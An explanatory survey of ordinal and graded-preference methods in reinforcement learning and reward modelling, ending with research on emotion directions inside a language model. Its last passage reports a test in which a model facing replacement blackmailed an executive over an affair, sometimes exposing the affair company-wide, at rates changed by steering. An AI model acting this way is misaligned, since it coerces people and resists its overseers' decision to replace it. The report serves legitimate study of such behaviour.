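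Only the position of the middle grade matters here. *Ordinal Decision Models for Markov Decision Processes* (Weng, 2012) shows that a designer can set the lowest grade to 0 and the highest to 1 without changing which policy is best, provided that all policies run for the same length of time. On that scale, "fine" is 0.1 in the first coding and 0.75 in the second, and the agent prefers walks whenever "fine" is above 0.5. If there are only two grades, such as pass and fail, the designer has no values left to choose.

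The turning point can differ when actions affect what happens next. *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards* (Weng, 2011) gives an example in which an agent can collect a small reward at every step, or take a big reward with a 50 per cent risk that the next step gives no reward. With γ = 0.5, the first policy has a return of 2 times the small reward and the second 1.6 times the big one. The second policy is better if the rewards are 1 and 2 (3.2 to 2), but the first is better if they are 9 and 10 (18 to 16).

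The order of the grades is enough to decide some choices. If one action is at least as likely as another to give "fine or better", and at least as likely to give "good", its average is at least as high under every coding that keeps the order. This relation, called stochastic dominance, doesn't rank the walk against the concert, because the walk is more likely to be at least fine and the concert is more likely to be good. Weng notes that dominance usually leaves too many policies unranked. A learner therefore needs another rule, and the methods below add different ones.

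### Choosing by the chance of a better grade

Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning*, replace the learned value of each action with a record of how often each grade follows it. The agent then compares actions by the probability that one gives a better grade than the other, counting a tie as half a win:

P(a beats b) = Σ p(g | a) × [P(b gives a worse grade than g) + ½ p(g | b)]

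The sum covers every grade g, and p(g | a) is the probability that action a gives that grade. An action's score is its average probability of beating each of the other actions. The table shows invented records for three ways to spend an evening.

| Action | Bad | Fine | Good | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| Walk | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.475 |
| Film | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

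The concert beats the walk with probability 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.6. It beats the film with probability 0.65, so its score is 0.625. This is the highest of the three, so the agent usually chooses the concert.

After each action, the agent updates its record D by

D ← D + α(e + γD′ − D)

where e has a 1 for the grade that has just arrived and a 0 for every other grade, and D′ is the record for the best action in the next situation. Suppose α is 0.1 and the person has a good walk, with nothing to follow. The walk's record changes from 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.09, 0.63 and 0.28. If more follows, later grades enter the record with a weight of γ, and the agent rescales the entries to add up to 1 before comparing actions. One amount therefore remains, the discount rate.

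Zap and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole, and Acrobot, in which a jointed arm has to swing itself up. They replaced each numerical reward with its rank. For comparison, they trained standard learners on the original rewards and on a rescaled version meant to imitate careless reward design. In CartPole, the ordinal learner that used a table reached good scores sooner than the standard one. In Acrobot, the standard learner with the original rewards did better in short runs. After 1,000 attempts with neural networks, the ordinal learner and the standard learner with the original rewards succeeded nearly every time, while the learner with rescaled rewards succeeded 60 per cent of the time. The ordinal method took up to about twice as much computing time.

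These results are less relevant to the coding problem than they seem, because the experiment did not test the effect of changing the middle grade's value relative to the others. The rescaling subtracted the lowest reward from every reward and divided the results by 100, which left the relative sizes of the gaps unchanged. It also moved the zero point, which can matter when attempts vary in length, and made all rewards small, which can slow a neural network's learning.

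The method gives a tie between the always-fine walk and the open-air concert, since each beats the other half the time. If it rains on slightly fewer than half of all evenings, the agent chooses the concert, however miserable a wet concert is. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), which applies ordinal rewards to a planning method, gives the example of a medical treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. If these outcomes are given any finite numbers, enough cures make up for a death. The paper argues that an ordinal scale avoids this trade-off. But choosing by the chance of a better grade still trades cures against deaths, at a rate of one for one. A treatment that cures 60 per cent of patients and kills the rest beats no treatment with a probability of 0.6, so the agent would choose it.

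*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives a numerical version of this problem. One action always earns 0, and another earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise. The second averages −1.1, but a learner that uses only comparisons moves towards it because it usually wins. Some methods that use reward amounts fail in the same way. GRPO, a common method for training language models, measures how many standard deviations each reward is from its group's average. In Yu's test, it chose the worse action in all 20 runs.

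### From grades to comparisons and ranks

Yu's own method does not need to add up grades over time. The agent makes eight attempts from the same starting point, and at each step a judge compares every pair of attempts still in progress by what happened from then on. An action gets +1 for each attempt its own attempt beats and −1 for each it loses to, and the average determines whether the action becomes more likely. In four simulated control tasks, the method's performance did not differ significantly from that of a version of GRPO that used numerical returns, but the results were precise enough to establish equivalence in only one task. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, a standard learner with numerical rewards scored about 4,490 and Yu's method scored about 1,480.

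In most of these experiments, a program produced the comparisons from the environment's numerical rewards. Those experiments show that the learner doesn't need to be given amounts, but not that it can learn from a person whose preferences have no amounts. Yu also ran a small pilot in which a language model compared attempts to land a spacecraft on the left half of a pad. In all five runs, almost every attempt that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27 per cent of attempts ended in a landing.

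The coding problem also arises in language-model training, because a reward model trained on comparisons may rank answers more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps only the rank of each reward. The best of eight answers gets 2, the worst gets −2 and the others are evenly spaced between them. In a summarising task, the largest model trained this way took 100 training steps to match the reward that GRPO reached at the end of its training. The scale of the reward model no longer matters, but even spacing is also a coding, because it puts two almost equally good answers as far apart as any other neighbours.

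*ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) instead splits a grade from 1 to 10 into a series of pass-or-fail tests: at least 2, at least 3, and so on. Adding up the passes would give back the original grade, with equal steps. One version first divides each test's result by its standard deviation within a group of answers. If four of eight answers pass a test, passing is worth 2 more than failing. If only one passes, it is worth about 3 more. The spacing between grades then depends on how many answers in the group pass each test, rather than on a designer's guess about how much better each grade is. With the better of two ways of weighting the tests, a model's average score on three benchmarks rose from 0.469 to 0.481.

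Another approach learns the numbers from the grades. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had people grade single behaviours instead of comparing pairs. Their training method pulls the predicted returns of all behaviours with the same grade towards the middle of a band, so the designer has to choose the bands. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, removed the bands by taking one behaviour from each grade, ranking the predicted returns and penalising differences between these ranks and the grades. This method matched or beat earlier ones on simulated robots.

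Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the grades contain no errors, the reward functions that minimise the penalty are exactly those that put behaviours with different grades in the right order. For the walk and the open-air concert, these include both 0, 1, 10 and 0, 1.5, 2. If the person grades only single evenings, the data fit both codings equally well, and details of the training process determine which one the model learns. An agent that then maximises the average of these rewards has the original problem again, except that no one chose the coding and the problem is harder to notice.

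### Choosing by a quantile

A median needs only an order, so a learner can maximise the median grade instead of the average. Gilbert and Weng (2016), in *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this idea to any quantile. For a chosen τ between 0 and 1, the upper τ-quantile of a policy is the best grade g for which

P(g or better) ≥ 1 − τ

The lower τ-quantile is the worst grade g for which the probability of g or worse is at least τ. The lower and upper τ-quantiles are usually the same, but they differ for the open-air concert when τ is 0.5. The concert's lower median is "bad" and its upper median is "good", so an agent using the lower median chooses the walk and one using the upper median chooses the concert. With τ = 0.3, the agent chooses the walk under either version, because it wants the best grade it can reach at least 70 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.6, it chooses the concert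 under either version. The designer has to choose τ instead of a number for "fine", which is easier for someone who knows how often they are willing to be disappointed.

To find the best policy, the agent first guesses a target grade. It receives 1 for ending at or above the target and 0 for ending below it, so maximising the average reward maximises the chance of reaching the target. If the best chance is less than 1 − τ, the agent lowers the target. Otherwise, it raises the target. Gilbert and Weng adjust the policy and the target at the same time, but the target more slowly. They tested the method on a model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, with τ at 0.3. The target settled at the fourth position in the order of outcomes, and the estimated chance of reaching it approached 0.7. Gilbert, Weng and Xu later applied a related algorithm to controlling a data centre in *Optimizing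 Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (2016).

A quantile ignores much about the outcomes on either side of it. With τ = 0.3, a plan that is good 70 per cent of the time and bad otherwise beats one that is good 69 per cent of the time and fine otherwise.

An agent that compares quantiles can also change its mind without learning anything unexpected. Weng's 2012 paper has an example that fits the free evening. Suppose a concert is bad with probability 0.48 and good with probability 0.52, while a walk is bad with probability 0.38 and fine with probability 0.62. The concert has the better median. Now suppose a coin toss will decide whether the person is free or has a family dinner, which is bad with probability 0.6 and fine with probability 0.4. Before the toss, a plan to go to the concert if free is bad with probability 0.54, so its median is "bad". A plan to walk if free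 is bad with probability 0.49, so its median is "fine". The agent therefore plans a walk, but prefers the concert once the person turns out to be free. This reversal violates the independence axiom of expected utility. Gilbert and Weng avoid it by having the agent stick to its original plan.

### Three evenings that beat one another

Choosing by the probability of winning has a different problem when there are more than two options. Suppose grades run from 1 to 9, and each evening below gives one of three grades with equal probability.

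| Evening | Possible grades | Beats | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | 2, 4, 9 | Walk | 5/9 |
| Walk | 1, 6, 8 | Film | 5/9 |
| Film | 3, 5, 7 | Concert | 5/9 |

The concert's 2 and 4 each beat only the walk's 1, and its 9 beats all three of the walk's grades, so the concert wins five of the nine comparisons. The other two rows work the same way. The cycle comes from the rule for comparing uncertain outcomes. It doesn't require conflicting or changing feelings, since every grade has a fixed place in a single order.

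Zap and colleagues avoid an endless cycle by averaging over the other actions, which gives each evening a score of 0.5. But the choice between two evenings depends on what else is available. If no cinema shows the film, the agent chooses the concert over the walk. If two cinemas show it, the walk scores 0.52, the concert 0.48 and each film 0.5, so the agent chooses the walk. Yu's method compares actions with what the agent currently does. An agent that mostly went to concerts would therefore shift towards films, then walks, then back to concerts. Yu's proof that the best policy is stable covers only environments without chance.

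Comparing every evening with the same fixed standard prevents cycles. In Weng's papers the standard is a reference point, such as a record of past evenings, and a grade's value is the share of those evenings that were no better. If 10 per cent of past evenings were bad, 20 per cent fine and 70 per cent good, the three grades are worth 0.1, 0.3 and 1, so the open-air concert scores 0.55 and the always-fine walk scores 0.3. If 60 per cent were bad, 30 per cent fine and 10 per cent good, the grades are worth 0.6, 0.9 and 1, so the concert scores 0.8 and the walk scores 0.9. These values have a clear meaning, but someone has to choose the reference point. Evenly spaced values, such as one, two and three stars, are equivalent to using a reference point in which every grade is equally common.

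### What the grades still have to mean

All these methods use the order of the grades, so "good" must be better than "fine" even when the two grades come from different situations. Combining grades from several steps into one record also requires that, apart from discounting, only how often each grade occurs matters. This may not hold for someone who wants one concert and one walk in a weekend.

Weng's 2011 paper shows that rankings based on such counts can imply amounts. Suppose a person can rank any two collections of grades, adding the same grade to both never changes the ranking, and any advantage, repeated often enough, can outweigh any other difference. Weng proves that each grade must then have a number such that the collection with the higher total always ranks higher. For example, if the person would rather have three fine evenings than two good ones and a bad one, "fine" must be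 above two thirds on a scale where "bad" is 0 and "good" is 1, even though the person never named an amount.

The grades must also be stable. For each of 1,000 prompts, Patel and colleagues had a language model grade the same eight answers 16 times. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the order is the same every time and close to 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.614, so even the order of the answers often changed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to give a probability for every grade instead of a single score. These probabilities can represent this uncertainty, but they don't show why a grade varies.

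The harm from unstable judgements depends on where the errors occur. In Yu's spacecraft task, reversing a quarter of all comparisons at random cut the basic learner's score from 262 to 70. When the same share of errors fell mainly on attempts of nearly equal quality, the score was 258. Uncertainty between two similar evenings should therefore do little harm, but a mood that reverses clear preferences could do a lot of harm.

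A gradual change in standards is harder to detect than random errors. Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge that people adjust their standards over time, and their method can merge or add grades during training, though their proof assumes grades without errors. Suppose someone enjoys concerts and walks equally but grades more strictly in autumn than in spring. If they call half their spring concerts good and the rest fine, but only a quarter of their autumn walks good and the rest fine, a concert has a 62.5 per cent chance of outranking a walk, counting ties as half. Asking them to compare a concert and a walk directly would help, because they would judge both by the same standard.

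## Learning from graded comparisons

Someone comparing a concert and a walk can also say how much better the preferred one is. Developers of language models collect many such graded comparisons. People read two responses to the same prompt, choose one, and pick a phrase such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". The reward model trained on their answers must output a number for each response, even though people didn't give one.

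### From comparisons to rewards

A reward model is usually a language model whose final layer the developers have replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of text. For each comparison, training adjusts the model to reduce a loss:

L = −log P

Here P is the probability that the logistic choice formula gives to the person's choice, based on r₁ − r₂, the reward of the chosen response minus that of the other. When the rewards differ by 0.5, P is 62 per cent and the loss is 0.47. Training pushes the rewards apart with a strength proportional to 1 − P, which is 38 per cent in this case. When they differ by 2, 1 − P is only 12 per cent, so the push is weaker, but it never reaches zero. The formula does not use the grade, so "slightly better" pushes two rewards apart as hard as "significantly better".

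*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language models, describes one way to use the grades. Annotators made over a million comparisons and graded each preference as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". The developers subtracted a margin from r₁ − r₂ in the formula, using larger margins for stronger preferences. If the margin for "significantly better" is 3, a difference of 2 counts as −1, and training pushes the rewards apart about six times as hard as it would without the margin. But the developers have to choose the margins, which is the same problem as deciding how many points "a bit" and "a lot" are worth.

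The reward model agreed with annotators more often when their preferences were stronger. On safety comparisons, the model trained for safety agreed with the annotator in 94.3 per cent of cases graded "significantly better", 76.3 per cent of those graded "better" and 65.7 per cent of those graded "slightly better". Agreement fell to 55.3 per cent for "negligibly better/unsure", close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. An annotator could choose that last grade either because they were sure the difference was tiny or because they could not tell which response was better.

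Meta's developers made less use of the grades in Llama 3, their next generation of models. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, point out that annotators again chose among four grades. In post-training, the stage that fits a model to people's preferences, the developers merged the top two grades and discarded the other two. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), they also dropped the margin, because it helped less as the data grew. This is a reasonable way to teach a model to recognise clearly better responses, but it discards every judgement of "a bit more", so the reward model can estimate small differences only by generalising from large ones.

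Keeping the grades seems to help a little. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on the same comparisons in three ways and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each contain a better and a worse response. The plain method and the method with margins both scored 91.5 per cent. The third method, which multiplies the loss by 1, 2 or 3 depending on the grade, scored 92.7 per cent. RewardBench measures only which response gets the higher reward, not whether the difference between the rewards is the right size.

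### Learning where one grade ends and the next begins

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, let the training data determine the boundaries between grades. They use ordinal regression, a statistical method for predicting ordered categories such as star ratings. The reward model computes the difference s between two rewards, and a series of thresholds divides the number line into one band for each grade. The probability of a grade is

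P = σ(upper − s) − σ(lower − s)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and "upper" and "lower" are the thresholds at the two ends of the band. The band around zero is for ties.

Suppose someone compares a concert with a walk using the grades "a bit better" and "a lot better", with thresholds at 0.5 and 2 in each direction. The table shows the probability of each answer when the concert's reward is 1 higher than the walk's and when the two rewards are equal.

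| Answer | Band | Probability if s = 1 | Probability if s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk a lot better | Below −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Walk a bit better | −2 to −0.5 | 13.5% | 25.8% |
| No difference | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | 24.5% |
| Concert a bit better | 0.5 to 2 | 35.4% | 25.8% |
| Concert a lot better | Above 2 | 26.9% | 11.9% |

If the person says the concert is a bit better, the loss is lowest when s is 1.25, the middle of that band. So if the model had put the concert 3 above the walk, training would bring the two rewards closer together, whereas the plain method would push them further apart. Training also moves the thresholds. If people often say "a lot" about pairs whose rewards differ by only 1, the threshold for "a lot" falls.

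Reisenzein and Junge used almost the same model to infer the intensity of disgust from verbal comparisons, but here a neural network computes the values. Like MACBETH, this method turns verbal grades into distances, but it treats inconsistent answers as noise instead of having the person correct them.

The programmer no longer has to decide what "a lot" is worth, but the result depends on other assumptions. One is that the noise is the same for every pair, which was not true of the judges in Thurstone's handwriting example. Afsharrad and colleagues also prove that once every training label falls in the right band, multiplying all the rewards and thresholds by a number above 1 always lowers the loss, so the numbers can grow without limit. They prevent this by penalizing large thresholds, and the strength of the penalty helps determine the scale.

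The team trained three language models on each of two data sets and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks. The version with the same thresholds in both directions had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 comparisons, and an older method, such as margins, had the highest in 4. On RewardBench, the same-threshold version scored from 4 points above the best older method to 4 points below it.

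The method has a clearer advantage in predicting the grades. On 448 new comparisons with seven possible labels, including ties, it predicted the exact label 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 per cent. The best figures for reward models trained by older methods, with thresholds fitted afterwards, were 16.1 and 48.7 per cent. But Wang and colleagues report that 22 per cent of the labels in this data set are ties and another 33 per cent are slight preferences. A model that always predicted a tie would therefore be exactly right about 22 per cent of the time and within one grade about 55 per cent.

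Afsharrad and colleagues also report that their method makes less severe errors. When it ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the two rewards differed by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for the plain method. However, these figures aren't directly comparable, because each model has its own reward scale and the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small. Multiplying a model's rewards by ten would make its errors ten times as severe by this measure without changing any of its rankings. The number of errors doesn't depend on the scale, and it fell from 433 to 282.

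In another test, the researchers randomly moved every training label up or down by one grade, and the RewardBench score hardly changed (84.6 per cent, compared with 84.3). This suggests that one-grade errors by annotators do little harm. It also shows that the benchmark depends little on exact grades, since this change turns "slightly better" into a tie or "better" but never reverses the preference.

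### When "slightly better" describes a population

In ordinal regression, a grade is a report of how large the difference seems to the person who gives it. Liu and colleagues instead treat a grade as an estimate of how many people would prefer the response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75 per cent of the population think it is better. The label is then a number z, with 0.75 for "slightly better", 0.5 for a tie and 1 for "better", and the loss is

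L = −z log P − (1 − z) log(1 − P)

For "slightly better", the loss is lowest when P is 0.75, which means a reward difference of 1.1. For a tie, it is lowest when the rewards are equal.

This gives each grade a definite number, but the number doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. Suppose everyone in a town likes concerts slightly more than walks. Under the instruction, they should answer "better", because they all prefer concerts, however slightly. If instead three quarters of the town love concerts and hate walks, and the rest feel the opposite, the right answer is "slightly better", even though everyone's preference is strong.

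The method assumes that the labels people give to a pair average out to the true share of the population. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in England in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Many were far off, but the average guess was 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. Guesses about other people's tastes may average out less well, because annotators who assume others share their taste will err in the same direction if they come from similar backgrounds.

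Given the assumption, Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades lower a standard measure of how easily a reward model can fit random noise. In their experiments, using five labels instead of two raised accuracy on RewardBench from 76.7 to 81.0 per cent for one small language model and from 82.4 to 85.8 per cent for another. But the researchers generated the labels with a large reward model, in a way that made the assumption true, so the experiments don't show whether people can judge what share of a population would agree with them.

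### Inferring strength from response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so response times could reveal preference strength without anyone putting it into words or numbers. But some people are faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares response times only within similar contexts, such as one annotator's answers, and uses only their order.

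Suppose someone chooses the concert over staying in after 1.2 seconds, the walk over staying in after 1.7 seconds, and the concert over the walk after 2.3 seconds. ResponseRank puts these choices in order from fastest to slowest and adds an item with a fixed value of 0 at the bottom. It then trains the reward model to make this ranking likely. The probability of the ranking is the chance of picking the items in that order, one at a time, when each item's chance is proportional to e^s and s is the chosen option's reward minus the other's. If staying in has a reward of 0, the walk 1 and the concert 1.5, the three differences are 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so

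P = 0.455 × 0.506 × 0.622 = 0.143

If the walk's reward were 0.5, the probability would be only 0.102. The response times therefore suggest that the walk's reward is closer to the concert's than to that of staying in. The method doesn't need to convert seconds into units of reward. The item at 0 encourages positive differences, so that the chosen option gets the higher reward. If a context contains only one comparison, the method is the same as plain training.

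In simulations where response times reflected preference strength, ResponseRank matched the plain method with 61 to 83 per cent of the data. Ranking by real response times worked poorly when Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models. The workers also had to grade and justify their preferences, which may have hidden the link between time and strength. Using their stated grades, "slight" or "clear", raised the score on a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 0.6 points, a gain that chance could easily explain. The best signal was agreement among the four workers who judged each pair, which raised the score by 3.0 points.

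However, agreement doesn't measure how strongly anyone feels. Four people may all slightly prefer the same response, or split two against two with strong feelings on both sides. The signal that helped most is therefore closer to the population share in Liu and colleagues' method than to the strength of one person's preference.

### What the winners of comparisons can't show

Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that even an unlimited number of comparisons without grades can't always identify the best model. In their example, two models respond to three prompts. Model A avoids a critical medical error on one prompt, which is worth 100 units of utility. Model B is slightly better on the other two, by 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but Model A is better by 99.6 units overall.

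The proof uses only two prompts. Suppose model A responds better to the first prompt and model B to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and prefers model A, while another cares more about the second and prefers model B. They agree about which response to each prompt is better, so they supply identical data. An algorithm that has only this data must select the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong model for one of them. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, because the developers would agree about those too.

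Coarse grades make such cases less common but don't rule them out. Suppose model A is "much better" on one prompt and model B is "better" on two others. One developer may value these differences at 100, 10 and 10, and another at 12, 10 and 10. Both would give the same grades, but the first should choose model A and the second model B.

A developer could also supply the missing information without numbers, by saying whether they would rather avoid the medical error or improve both of the other responses. This choice compares improvements across prompts, while the theorem covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. ResponseRank also ranks differences across prompts. With a reliable measure of strength, its rankings would settle the case with two prompts by showing which difference is larger. They wouldn't always settle the case with three, which depends on whether one large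 difference outweighs two smaller ones combined.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking people the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. They then train the reward model to bring the difference between the two responses' rewards, r₁ − r₂, close to that amount, w, by minimising (r₁ − r₂ − w)². They prove that with enough data this method always selects the best model.

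Five labellers stated amounts for over 25,000 pairs of responses but didn't have to pay them. They reported that naming an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing the better response. On pairs held out from training, the model trained on amounts had a mean squared error 55.92 per cent smaller than the model trained only on which response was better. The amounts therefore follow a pattern that a model can learn. But the test scored both models on predicting the stated amounts, which only one had been trained on, so it doesn't show that the amounts measure preference strength.

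Another experiment is better evidence because it tests the methods against a separate judgement. Labellers stated amounts for three prompts, then said which of two models they preferred overall. The models differed only on those prompts. In 401 cases, the method based on amounts selected a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for the method based on order. But the same people made both judgements, and they may have reached their overall preference by adding up their own amounts. The researchers had tried several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which makes a chance result more likely.

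Including amounts when training full language models on the real data changed which comparisons the models got right more than how many. Both models ranked about 51 per cent of new pairs correctly. The model trained on amounts did slightly better where the responses differed in substance (47.2 per cent against 44.8) and worse where they differed in style (55.6 against 66.7).

The proof that this remedy works assumes that the developer's preferences are complete and satisfy the other axioms of expected utility, and that an extra dollar is always worth the same to them. Dropping these assumptions would undermine the remedy. Someone who can't say whether an accurate response is better than a kind one may still enter an amount if the form asks for it, and the reward model will then treat that amount as a real preference. Methods that use only order would still fail without these assumptions,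 because the wider range of preferences would still include those of the two developers in the first proof.

Willingness to pay was insensitive to quantity when people relied on feeling, as with the DVDs in the study by Pham's team. Suppose a labeller with the same tendency would pay $10 to correct one dangerous error in a response, only $15.50 to correct two, and $6 to improve the wording of another response. A model that corrects both errors scores 15.5 points. A model that corrects one and improves the wording scores 16, so the method selects it and leaves a dangerous error in place. The reward may accurately represent the labeller's feelings, since the second error hardly added to their alarm, but on reflection they would probably want both errors corrected.

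### Ties, disagreement and changes of mind

The methods differ most in how they handle ties.

| Method | Ties | Disagreement between people | One person's changing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparisons | Usually leaves them out | Opposite answers bring the rewards closer together | Same as disagreement |
| Ordinal regression | Gives them their own band | Treats it as noise around one difference | Same noise |
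| Population shares | Counts them as 0.5 | Estimates it, since it is what the labels describe | Assumes that they average out |
| ResponseRank | Discards them | Can use it as a sign of a weak preference | Has no separate treatment |
| Willingness to pay | Can use an amount of zero | Rescales each person's amounts and fits an average | Fits an average |

Much of the disagreement between judges disappears before training starts. For HelpSteer2, three to five people judged each pair and had to say which response was better. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar grades for each pair, averaged them and rounded the result. If two people slightly preferred one response and a third slightly preferred the other, the pair became a tie. They left these ties out of training. The training and test sets used by Afsharrad and colleagues add up to the full 9,125 pairs, so they appear to have kept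 the ties. Their band for "no difference" would therefore partly represent small disagreements.

The HelpSteer2 developers also removed the 10 per cent of tasks in which even the three most similar grades were more than two points apart. With these and the ties gone, agreement rose from 0.489 to 0.878, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The filtering makes the data easier to learn from, but it also removes the pairs on which people have strong opposing preferences.

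Groups of annotators can also use the same words differently. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that annotators from one company mostly gave firm judgements, while those from another more often answered "slightly better". The companies may have trained their annotators differently, or the second group may have had easier prompts, where the responses differed less. If training caused the difference, applying a single set of thresholds to both groups would make a difference in wording look like a difference in preference strength. Whitfill and Slocum reduce a similar problem by dividing each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts. This removes differences in how freely people name large sums, but also any real difference in how strongly they feel.

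None of the methods represents a preference that depends on the person's state. Suppose someone says the concert is a lot better when they are rested and the walk is a lot better when they are tired, and gives each answer equally often. Ordinal regression would give both options about the same reward. With the thresholds in the earlier example, the predicted probability of "no difference" or "a bit better" would then be 76 per cent, although the person never gives either answer. Willingness to pay has the same problem, because $10 in one direction and $10 in the other average to zero.

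HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and MultiPref include several people's answers to each question, but these can't show whether any of those people would answer differently next week. To find out, developers would have to ask the same people again on other days and record whether they were tired. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest limiting ResponseRank's comparisons of response times to answers from the same labelling session. That would account for tiredness slowing someone's answers, but not for tiredness changing what they prefer, such as whether they would rather go for a walk.

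## Emotion-like evaluations inside a trained language model

In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict human-written text. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning with rewards that may come from a reward model. The model receives no rewards when people use it, so any evaluation that affects its choices then must be in the network itself. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such evaluations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic.

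### Finding directions for 171 emotions

While a model reads, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called its activity, for every token (a word or part of a word). To find the pattern of activity that goes with each of 171 emotion words, such as "blissful", "hostile" and "brooding", the team had the model write 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, without using the emotion word or a direct synonym. They ran the resulting 205,200 stories back through the model and averaged its activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. They then subtracted the average for all emotions from each emotion's average.

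The result is a direction for each emotion. If the activity consisted of only two numbers, they might average 3 and 1 in blissful stories and 1 and 1 in all stories. The "blissful" direction would then be 2 and 0, an increase in the first number and no change in the second. The team also removed patterns that varied strongly in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these probably had causes other than emotion. They could then measure how far the activity at any token pointed in each of the 171 directions.

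### Sixty-four activities

To test whether these directions have anything to do with preference, the team wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, A or B. They compared how strongly it tended to answer with each letter. Every activity met every other in both positions, which makes 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs. From the results they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as chess organisations do for players. In the usual Elo formula, the probability that the first option wins is

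P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores. This is the logistic choice formula with a different unit, since 174 Elo points correspond to a difference of 1 in reward.

The team then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion directions at the words describing the activity. Activities with higher "blissful" readings tended to have higher Elo scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those with higher "hostile" readings tended to have lower ones (−0.74). Each direction on its own therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the scores. The table gives some of the results.

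| Activity | Elo score | "Blissful" reading | "Hostile" reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly admit being uncertain or possibly wrong | 2885 | 0.004 | −0.008 |
| Be trusted with something important to someone | 2465 | 0.009 | −0.001 |
| Brainstorm wild ideas without constraints | 2023 | 0.038 | −0.013 |
| Format data into tables and spreadsheets | 1374 | 0.008 | −0.009 |
| Work on something genuinely boring | 1159 | 0.023 | −0.024 |
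| Help someone defraud elderly people | 583 | −0.009 | 0.022 |

Boring work has a higher "blissful" reading and a lower "hostile" reading than admitting uncertainty, yet it scores 1,726 points lower. So the choices must depend on something these two directions don't measure.

A correlation also doesn't show whether the directions influence the choices. The team tested this by steering, or adding a direction to the model's activations while it reads. They split the activities into two groups of 32, steered the model only on the words for one group, and repeated all the comparisons. Adding the "blissful" direction raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" direction lowered them by 303. If an activity had an even chance of being chosen over an option whose score stayed the same, the first change would raise that chance to 77 per cent and the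 second would lower it to 15 per cent. Across the 35 emotions tested, the size of the shift closely followed each emotion's original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

This is good evidence that the directions affect choice, but steering may have changed the model's understanding of the options as well as its evaluation of them. When asked to describe defrauding elderly people, the model called it "a delightful and heartwarming activity" under moderate steering towards "blissful". At the higher strength used in the preference experiment, it wrote about brightening someone's day and did not mention fraud. A choice based on such a misreading would reflect a changed belief about the option rather than a changed liking for it. A shift in preferences at a strength too low to distort the descriptions would be more convincing evidence that steering changes evaluation.

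### More than pleasant or unpleasant

A system can therefore contain evaluations that vary by degree and influence its choices without being rewards. The number of dimensions these evaluations need depends on the behaviour. For choices between activities, pleasantness captures much of the link between emotions and preference. The more pleasant a language model rated an emotion, the more positively its direction correlated with preference (r = 0.76).

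Pleasantness explains much less about behaviour under pressure. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive responsible was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of trials. Slight steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and the same amount of steering towards "calm" lowered it to zero. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, even though only one is pleasant. Steering towards "angry" had its largest effect at moderate strength, because at higher strength the model exposed the affair to the whole company and lost its leverage. A single score from good to bad could not reproduce these results.

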